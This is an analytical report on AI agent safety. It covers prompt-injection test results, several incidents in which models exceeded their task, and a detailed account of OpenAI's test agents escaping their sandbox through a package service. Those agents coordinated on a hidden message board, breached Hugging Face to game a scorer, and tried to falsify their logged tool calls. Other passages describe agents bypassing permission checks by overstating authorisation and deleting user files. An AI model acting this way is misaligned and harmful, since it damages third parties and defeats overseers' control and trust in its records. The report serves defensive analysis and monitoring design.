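The table shows Fable 5.1's results in Shade's tests and in Anthropic's own browser test, which allows ten attempts per scenario. The safeguards in the last column are a screen that checks tool results for injections and, in the browser test, auto mode's reviewer.

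| Test | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a screen, Shade | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
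| Using a browser, attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | No successes in 110 scenarios |

The safeguards cut successful attempts in the coding tests by more than three quarters. But with 200 attempts, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. A developer who looked only at the success rate per attempt would miss this.

The coding results also show how quickly a good score can become outdated. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without any safeguards. By September, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, a newer model. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but February's perfect score was probably due in large part to a weaker attacker.

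Anthropic considers the stronger test deliberately harsh. Shade practised on the same scenarios it was later scored on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every failure. This argument is fair for a company's private agent but less convincing for a popular coding agent, because an attacker can get a copy and practise on it unobserved. Shade also trained only against earlier models, a disadvantage such an attacker would not have.

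Most of Fable 5.1's failures in coding came from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers requests Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers flag as suspicious. All of the stronger attacker's successes came from the older model's responses, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The classifiers are meant to guard against malicious users, but they seem to have made the product easier to attack through prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

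The 2,826 requests are the best evidence here for trusting a model's judgement, but they don't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune. Even if the requests had been independent, a true success rate of about 0.1% could still have produced no successes. The classifiers may also have diverted the most dangerous attacks before they reached Fable 5.1.

New models also do not always improve on earlier ones. Sonnet 5 was much harder to attack than Opus 5 in the stronger coding test, with a rate of 19.47% when both models used extended reasoning. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, refused 85.71% of malicious computer-use requests, compared with 93.75% for Opus 5. But it refused more malicious requests to Claude Code than Opus 5 did, at 90.3% compared with 83.6%. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily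 than Opus 5 does, and GTG-1002 used such a claim to get its agents to cooperate.

### Failures without an attacker

AISI did 43 runs of a cyber test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of those runs and affected real people and organisations. The attempt to get malicious code past an open-source maintainer also happened during AISI's cyber testing.

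The 21% rate (nine of 43 runs) is not an estimate for everyday work, because AISI had asked the model to break into something, allowed it to use the internet and turned off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases. The result does show that a model pursuing a legitimate goal can go beyond its task even when no one has planted a hostile instruction. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

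Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the open internet. A model that believes its targets are simulated has little reason to spare them, even if its intentions are good. Blocking the connection would have protected the organisations whatever the models believed.

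These cases also show how long such failures can go unnoticed. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It discovered the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, because the first scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. That is encouraging, but the model probably had no chance to reach a real system in most of those transcripts, so four in 481 million is not a useful failure rate.

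SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. According to Townsend's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026), the agents posted for three months and evaded attempts to moderate their posts.

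Satter reports for Reuters that the agents used the wiki to help them cheat in tests, among other things. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards. Editing a public wiki is usually harmless, and a reviewer who judged each edit separately might have approved many of them. The number of edits would have been a better warning. The agents averaged about 190 posts a day over three months, and a simple cap on writes to any one outside site could have stopped them on the first day.

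OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks before the researchers published their report. OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by CTech that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand". Fortune (2026) notes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, though the EU's AI Act may have required it, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report. When disclosure is voluntary, it is hard for outsiders to judge how reliable agents are, because a company can publish its test scores without disclosing its failures.

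OpenAI has had other such cases besides the wiki. One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and in October the company disclosed that some agents had read routine instructions as wider permission. Anthropic has found similar behaviour in its own staff's agents. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few very rare cases, it started sub-agents with permission checks turned off. The model was trying to finish the user's task and, as far as Anthropic could tell, had no goal of its own.

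These cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions (individual model responses) that Anthropic monitored. At 0.01%, a million completions would include about 100 such cases. The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only what the monitoring caught.

Ordinary users have also lost data. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) lists an incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent. An AI system wrote the summary from press coverage, so it is weaker evidence than the developers' own investigations. It also does not indicate how many sessions went well.

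### Two readings of the same numbers

People who would give models more responsibility can point to rapid improvement. Single attacks on a Claude model operating a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time in February and 0.07% in September, in broadly similar tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports further progress in November. In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol when working as an agent.

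However, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. Socket sells protection against such attacks, but its information comes from OpenAI's own system card. Astra's 0% therefore applies only to the situations in the test that produced it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

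Sceptics argue that an average success rate is the wrong measure when an attacker chooses the inputs. Attackers look for a situation where the agent fails and then reuse it, rather than sampling situations at random. On this view, cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.1% means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This helps, particularly if each attempt risks detection, but it does not stop someone who can automate the work.

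Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different deployments. A falling average error rate is a good reason to trust a model more when mistakes are accidental, small and easy to reverse. Suppose a team's agent edits files in a sandbox with backups, reads only material the team wrote, and makes a bad edit in 0.01% of a million actions. If each of the 100 mistakes takes ten minutes to fix, the team spends about 17 hours on repairs, which is probably less than it would spend approving actions. A better model would reduce that time further. Developers still need to limit the damage a single accident can do, since one deleted database could do more harm than all the other mistakes together.

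The sceptics' reading fits agents that take in text from strangers and can do something an attacker would value. Examples include an accounts agent that reads invoices from anyone and can pay them, and a coding agent that handles public bug reports while holding a publishing credential, as Cline's did. In these deployments, even a rate of 0.07% gives an attacker a reasonable chance of success after enough attempts, so something other than the model has to limit the damage.

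Many agents fall in between. If a web-browsing research assistant has no logins, no private data and no way to publish, its developer can reasonably rely on the model to recognise most attacks, but that changes once the assistant is connected to the company's email.

The developers don't rely on their models' judgement alone. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells customers that its monitoring can miss problems and that they should keep human approval for consequential actions. After the July intrusion involving Hugging Face, OpenAI announced both stricter alignment requirements and more isolated sandboxes. Automated reviewers add protection, but they also make mistakes. Agents sometimes choose more powerful tools than they need, even when no one is attacking them.

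### What would settle it

A useful test of this disagreement would have skilled attackers target the current model, with all its safeguards, in a realistic deployment, and let them practise for months with a large reward for success. More tests with fixed attacks won't resolve it, because the sceptics already expect models to do well on those. If the attackers' success rate stayed near zero as they gained time and experience and as new attackers joined, the case for relying on the model would be much stronger. If each better attacker raised the rate again, as the stronger version of Shade did in coding, the sceptics would be right to treat low scores as temporary.

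The test would also have to be large. To be 95% confident that a success rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 independent attempts with no successes. The browser test of Fable 5.1 with auto mode had 1,100 attempts, which can rule out only rates above roughly 0.3%, and only for attacks like the ones it used.

The missing evidence on accidents is a count of failures in ordinary use and of the consequential actions the agents took. Developers have much of this information in their logs. An outside body would need to check the count against those logs, because Anthropic's first scan missed one of its four incidents and the public learned about the wiki from independent researchers.

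## Does isolation hold? The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

People who doubt a model's judgement often rely on isolation to limit the damage when the model fails. In July 2026, isolation failed at OpenAI while its agents were taking a test of hacking ability in a sandbox with no direct internet access. The agents got online through a service that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

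The July 2026 intrusion is the best publicly documented failure of isolation. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. It was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the only evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

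### A test with the safeguards off

The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular software. An agent has to exploit a flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The best model in the results published that May succeeded on 157, according to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it ran them without the classifiers, system prompts and auto-review that protect its products. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with reduced safeguards.

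Each agent ran in its own container. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let the containers contact Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy, which could download packages from the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents at around this time |
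| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service and scanned the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | After another alert, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Got online again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, using a rebuilt service |
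| 11–13 July | Compromised Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the intruders |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly |
| 19–21 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI investigated an alert on 19 July, linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events and found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports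 that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

The agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. These included credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

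### An indirect path to the internet

OpenAI assumed that agents with no direct internet connection would stay offline. But the agents could contact the package service, which needed the internet to work. They exploited previously unknown flaws to make it send requests for them. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's corrected release lists eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

On 9 July, an agent took over the virtual machine that hosted its container and tried to connect directly to the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package service. Anthropic's caution about allowed domains should apply to internal services too, because if an agent finds a way to control a service that its sandbox is allowed to contact, it can reach whatever that service can reach.

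### One credential for many workloads

Many of OpenAI's research workloads logged in to the package service with the same credential. Sharing it may have seemed harmless because it was meant for installing packages. In June, agents exploited a flaw that let them use the credential to gain administrator access.

Horatau (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the package service could not distinguish workloads that shared a login, even though they ran in separate containers. Separate credentials would have solved that problem but not removed the flaw, which could presumably have given any agent with a valid login administrator access.

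OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared credential on 5 and 6 July and blocked the flaw. This did not restore the separation between workloads, because the rebuilt service still accepted some requests without a login. The agents used these requests to start communicating again.

### Separate runs that could exchange messages

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but any agent could write to the package service and read what others had written. The agents therefore didn't need to hack anything to create the first message board. It began on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file missing from its task.

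By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR puts the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands, so probably no more than about 6% of them were on the board. But of the 533 agents already active there when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. An unusual behaviour can therefore have large effects when thousands of agents share a service, because the few that find a way out can tell the rest.

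Communication between agents also weakened limits on individual runs. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and their discoveries stayed on the board after their runs ended. Capping one agent's steps or running time does little to limit the group if the other agents can continue its work.

The messages also steered agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after recognising that Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The effect was much like prompt injection, although no outside attacker had written the message. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data, but this could not protect Hugging Face while hundreds of others continued.

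### Alerts that did not stop the work

OpenAI had several opportunities to intervene before the intrusion. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network, but they let the test continue. On 5 July, staff treated the problem as a compromise of the package service, repaired the service and resumed testing two days later. The leaders responsible for that response did not recognise that the messages were significant, although another team had noticed some in May.

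*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticises these missed chances, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. People had seen the warnings and judged that the work could go on, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

The agents were back online on 8 July, but OpenAI did not begin shutting down the tests until 19 July. In the meantime, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

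The delay gave the agents time to compromise more systems. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a stolen signing key in a readable part of the package service and used it to create a new administrator credential. Horatau blames a poor clean-up after the first compromise. But in OpenAI's timeline, the service's signing key was stolen on 13 July, a week after the clean-up. If this was the same key, OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to remove.

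### Impossible tasks and long runs

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700)).

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's designers did not intend this, but it is hard to tell beforehand whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task.

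Agents were also more likely to probe the sandbox and join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow. The effect of longer reasoning is hard to separate from the effect of impossible tasks, because an agent stuck on an impossible task is also likely to use more of its budget. The research model's training in persistence probably contributed too.

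Much of the agents' effort was unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted those flags, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained them. But the agents believed the scorer would check, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

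OpenAI's training may have encouraged this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

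Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticises OpenAI for assessing the risk only at the start of the test. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, he argues that a long task can create new risks as the agent gains capabilities, and that each change should prompt a decision on whether to continue. A harness could do part of this by pausing a run that takes far longer than usual or starts contacting unfamiliar services.

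### Would the production safeguards have helped?

OpenAI has since run ExploitGym with the harness and system prompts from its products. In preliminary experiments, this reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI has not published the underlying rates, so it isn't clear how often the models still did it.

Even a hundredfold reduction might leave some risk at this scale, because it would still leave about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to METR, a single agent found both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract data from the company's servers. But so few agents might never have formed a group, and the attack depended heavily on the group.

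OpenAI also ran auto-review on records of the incident, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging, but a replay cannot show what persistent agents would have done after a refusal.

METR's findings suggest another problem for reviewers. The agents were trying to falsify the records of their own actions, and in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), the recorded tool call sometimes differed from the command that ran. All the examples METR found were small tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive, which is hard to reconcile with METR's account. A reviewer can judge only the call it receives, so the harness has to ensure that the same call runs.

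In its third test, OpenAI examined monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these evaluations. It calculates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the result is better evidence that they would catch a repeat than that they would catch something new. The agents also wrote openly about cheating, which a more secretive model might not do.

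An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this works as intended, agents would have about an hour between detection and the pause. That could have limited the damage considerably, because the agents took most of a day to spread from one Hugging Face server to several clusters.

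### The redesign

OpenAI's new design assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine.

| Boundary | Earlier assumption | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Around the agent's code | Containers would keep agents away from other systems | High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines |
| Network | Agents without a direct connection would stay offline | Separate controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, which workloads should be unable to alter |
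| Supporting services | The package service would only supply packages | OpenAI removed Artifactory from these sandboxes and is isolating, restricting or replacing other services |
| Between runs | Agents in separate runs would work alone | Monitoring for unauthorised coordination, and training to distrust instructions from unverified agents |
| Response | Staff would recognise when to stop a test | Rules for pausing work, and tools to halt every run of a given type |
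| Testing | A sandbox that had passed its tests would hold | Regular automated attacks by OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI aims to make continuous |

The two network layers are useful only if they fail independently. If each has a 1% chance of failing against a particular attack and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But if both depend on the same administrator account, an agent that takes over the account defeats both, so the second layer adds almost nothing. This is why OpenAI wants to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

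The regular tests are needed because earlier validation can miss flaws, and later changes to software or settings can break a boundary that used to hold. OpenAI had validated the old sandbox before the incident, but its agents later found flaws that the validation had missed.

The redesign leaves at least one indirect path to the internet, because high-risk workloads may still use a service that provides cached web content when a job requires it. In May, agents in another workload used OpenAI's web cache to create files on Hugging Face and relay requests to other sites. OpenAI has since restricted access, but such a service deserves especially thorough testing.

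OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on new models for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and test them by attacking them, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time.

### Poor hygiene or unusually capable agents?

Horatau regards the incident as an ordinary security failure. OpenAI had trained the agents to find flaws, then put them in an environment where they could all reach one service with internet access. For decades, designers of browsers and similar software have planned on the assumption that a sandbox will eventually fail. Higgins (2026) likewise argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents and that commentators too readily accepted the industry's account of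 the agents' power.

Much of the evidence supports this view. The message board did not depend on a flaw, the first Hugging Face credentials were already public, and the Linux flaw that agents exploited on 19 July was already known. OpenAI's staff also had a clear warning two weeks before the intrusion.

Others think ordinary precautions are no longer enough. Security experts told Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, that developers may have to test the models with the strongest cyber abilities in air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI itself treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

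The strongest evidence for their position is that the July repairs did not contain the agents. OpenAI blocked the known flaws, revoked credentials and rebuilt the package service, as a security team normally would. The agents found another way out less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. They then found new flaws at Hugging Face, a separate company with its own defences. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's cases support Horatau's view more than the experts', though, because a set-up mistake had left those models connected to the internet.

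The disagreement depends partly on what counts as hygiene. Fixing known flaws was clearly not enough. Removing the connection probably would have been, because during the Hugging Face intrusion the agents went around OpenAI's outbound rules without breaking them. With packages installed in advance and no shared service, the agents would have had to defeat the virtual machine and the network controls themselves. They might have managed that eventually, but the published accounts contain no example of it.

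Strictly applying familiar principles would therefore probably have prevented this intrusion. Developers now need to apply them more strictly than before. A service with an undiscovered flaw might once have stayed secure for years because few people had the time and skill to look for it, but developers now have to plan for agents that can find such a flaw within days.

### What applies to ordinary deployments

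Most companies' agents are much less likely to behave this way. They usually run with production safeguards, do work unrelated to hacking, and don't share one service with thousands of other agents. OpenAI's later tests, though preliminary, suggest that production safeguards make a large difference.

Indirect network paths are common in ordinary deployments, however. The parser-bug agent's sandbox might block the internet but allow access to the company's package mirror, build cache or logging service. For each one, its developer should find out:

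- whether the service can contact the internet
- whether the agent can write to it
- whether other runs use the same login
- whether one run can read what another has written

A read-only mirror that contains only vetted packages and has no internet access would avoid most of these problems, as would the two-phase set-up in Codex's cloud version.

Broken tasks are common too. Files go missing, logins expire and tests fail for reasons an agent cannot fix. The agent that left the first note on OpenAI's message board was only looking for a missing file. Developers can tell agents that "I could not complete this" is an acceptable result, and have the harness end the run after a set number of failed attempts. Both measures take little effort and make an agent less likely to probe its sandbox.

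Companies also need to prepare for attacks by other people's agents. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where any attacker could have found them. The owners could have prevented the credentials' use by revoking them. The agents then spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

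When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

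## Who can see a harmful chain, and who can stop it?

For nine days after the July 2026 intrusion began, Hugging Face had logs of it but did not know whose agents were responsible, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not connected them to the intrusion. Evidence of a harmful chain is often split this way because the model provider, the company that deploys the agent and the owners of its tools each record different steps. If every step looks ordinary to whoever records it, it isn't obvious who should be required to detect the whole operation.

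### What each party can see and stop

A model provider receives requests from many customers and can compare them. When attackers run their own agent, the provider may also be the only honest party before the agent reaches a target. GTG-1002's tasks looked innocent one at a time, but Anthropic's monitoring detected the group's sustained activity. However, a provider usually can't check whether a user has permission to test a network, and it receives no requests from an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately.

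A deployer knows what the agent was supposed to do. OpenAI holds that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), executives at security vendors and resellers similarly say that businesses can no longer assume a provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. These companies sell additional safeguards, but they are right that a provider has little idea which customer records a particular agent should read.

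The owner of a tool is closest to the tool's effects. A payment service, for example, can refuse a payment regardless of what led up to it. But a tool's owner sees only the requests sent to that tool, so a mail service may deliver an attachment without any sign that the agent has just copied it from a payroll database.

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief divides the work among several groups. It asks model developers to anticipate how others will deploy their models, defend against prompt injection and memory poisoning, and help others add safeguards. It says deployers should isolate agents, limit their access, watch for unusual behaviour and keep audit logs where appropriate. Shops and websites that agents visit may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant or withdraw.

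The brief lists tool and harness providers as a separate group but, surprisingly, assigns them no specific duties, even though it calls the harness a natural control point for monitoring, logging and enforcement. The brief does not cover attackers who use agents for their own intrusions, so it does not settle who should have caught GTG-1002.

The table combines the Forum's division with inferences about what each party's position allows.

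| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and answers from many accounts, including tool results in the prompts | Whether the user's story is true, or the final effect on a customer's systems | Answers, API keys and accounts |
| Harness operator, often the deployer or the provider | Each tool call, result and approval in a run | Everything a program does after a tool call starts it | The next tool call or the whole run |
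| Deployer | The assigned task, the agent's identity, and logs from its own machines and network | Similar activity at other companies | The run, the agent's credentials and outbound traffic |
| Tool owner | Requests to its own service and their effects | The user's request and the agent's steps elsewhere | The request and any tokens the tool owner issued |
| User | The purpose of the task | Most of the individual steps | The run and any permissions the user granted |
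| Outside victim | Activity on its own systems | Whose agent it is and what its task was | Access to its own systems |

The division also depends on who runs the harness. OpenAI explains that when a company runs an agent on its own infrastructure, the company controls the machine, the credentials and the access rules, while the provider runs the model and processes whatever the company sends it. When the provider runs the whole platform, it takes on more of the security work, but the company still decides who may use the agent, which data the agent may reach and when someone must approve an action. Before an incident happens, the company should find out what evidence the provider could supply.

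The deployer seems best placed to catch an agent that has been diverted by hostile text or that oversteps unprompted, because it can compare the agent's actions with the assigned task. When the deployer is the attacker, the provider has to catch the operation where the model runs, and the target has to catch it where the attack arrives.

### Single calls and whole sequences

A check that examines each tool call separately can miss most short harmful chains and still interrupt most long legitimate runs. Suppose it flags 5% of the disguised steps in a harmful chain and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate calls, and that its decisions are independent. A chain of five disguised steps then gets through with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%. A legitimate run of 200 calls sets off at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

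Adjusting the threshold cannot fix both problems. To catch 90% of five-step chains, the check would need to flag about 37% of disguised steps. To interrupt only 5% of honest 200-call runs, it could flag at most about 0.026% of honest calls. A disguised step would therefore have to be roughly 1,400 times as likely as an honest one to trigger the check, even though it is designed to look honest.

In practice, a check's decisions are not independent. If it accepts a cover story once, it will probably accept it again, so more than 77% of chains might get through. False alarms also tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, such as security testing, so the check would probably interrupt fewer than 63% of honest runs.

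A sequence monitor records calls and judges each new one together with the earlier ones, so it can combine weak evidence. Suppose one run in 10,000 is a theft, and each of five steps is three times as common in thefts as in honest work. No single step would justify an alert. If the steps are independent, all five together are 3^5 = 243 times as common in thefts, which raises the probability of theft from 0.01% to about 2.4%. That would justify a closer look but not an automatic shutdown. After ten such steps, the probability would be about 86%.

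Waiting for more steps makes a monitor more accurate, but it also gives the agent time to do harm. A review of the finished run has the most evidence but comes too late to prevent harm from that run. For irreversible actions, developers still need a fixed rule or an approval step that applies before the action runs. Sequence monitoring is more useful for patterns that nobody anticipated when writing the rules.

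A longer record helps less if an attacker can spread the work over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps its record across accounts. It caught this kind of misuse 30% earlier in an attack than standard monitors did, and added negligible delay to about 99% of traffic. When testers attacked the system for two months, the monitor also helped against jailbreaks, because they reused variants of the same prompt in different accounts.

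Catching an attack 30% earlier does not necessarily prevent it. If a standard monitor raised the alarm after ten steps, this one might raise it after seven, when the data could already be gone. The result does support having providers do some of the monitoring, since a deployer normally cannot compare its traffic with other customers' traffic. Within one company, the deployer can do something similar by keeping a single record for a task and all its sub-agents.

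### What separated the high-risk accounts

Providers also need to know which patterns to look for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 observations of that activity to MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

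Several familiar warning signs were poor guides to risk. The attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used had a correlation of 0.27. About 80% of the attackers used Claude Code, but their risk did not differ measurably from that of attackers who used only the chat interface or the API.

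Hands-on use of the model inside networks that attackers had already broken into was a stronger sign of high risk than using it for preparation. Most of the 832 accounts used it for preparation, such as writing malicious software, and only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, and no other technique predicted high risk as well.

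Orchestration, the software that lets an agent carry out one stage of an attack after another, also mattered. GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers and fewer than several low-risk ones. A monitor that counted techniques would not have singled it out.

The study included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and that had left enough detail to classify, so it leaves out attackers who avoided detection. The scoring gives lateral movement and similar techniques the most weight, so the weighting must explain some of their link with high scores. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

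Even so, the findings are a good reason to monitor what an agent does with its results. Anthropic is developing signals to detect long autonomous sequences, changes of direction the model chooses itself, and operations that rely on connected tools. MITRE's catalogue does not yet have entries for this kind of behaviour, so companies that classify alerts only by MITRE techniques could overlook it.

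These signals will also flag legitimate users, because system administrators and authorised testers move between machines too. A deployer can often tell legitimate activity from harmful activity more easily than a provider can. If the parser-bug agent started logging in to other servers, its owner would know at once that the task did not require it.

### A log that connects the steps

Responders can reconstruct a chain only if the records of its steps share some identifiers. OpenAI's August guide lists a minimum set of fields. The table fills them in with invented details for an accounts agent that sends a file to an outside auditor.

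| Field | Example entry | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the task | An accounts clerk, who asked for summary totals | Whether anyone authorised the work |
| Agent's identity and task | Accounts agent, task 311 | Which run to stop |
| Action | Send report.csv | What the agent attempted |
| Destination | The auditor's email address | Where the data was going |
| Approval | The clerk approved this version of the file at 14:02; one use so far | Whether the approval covered this action |
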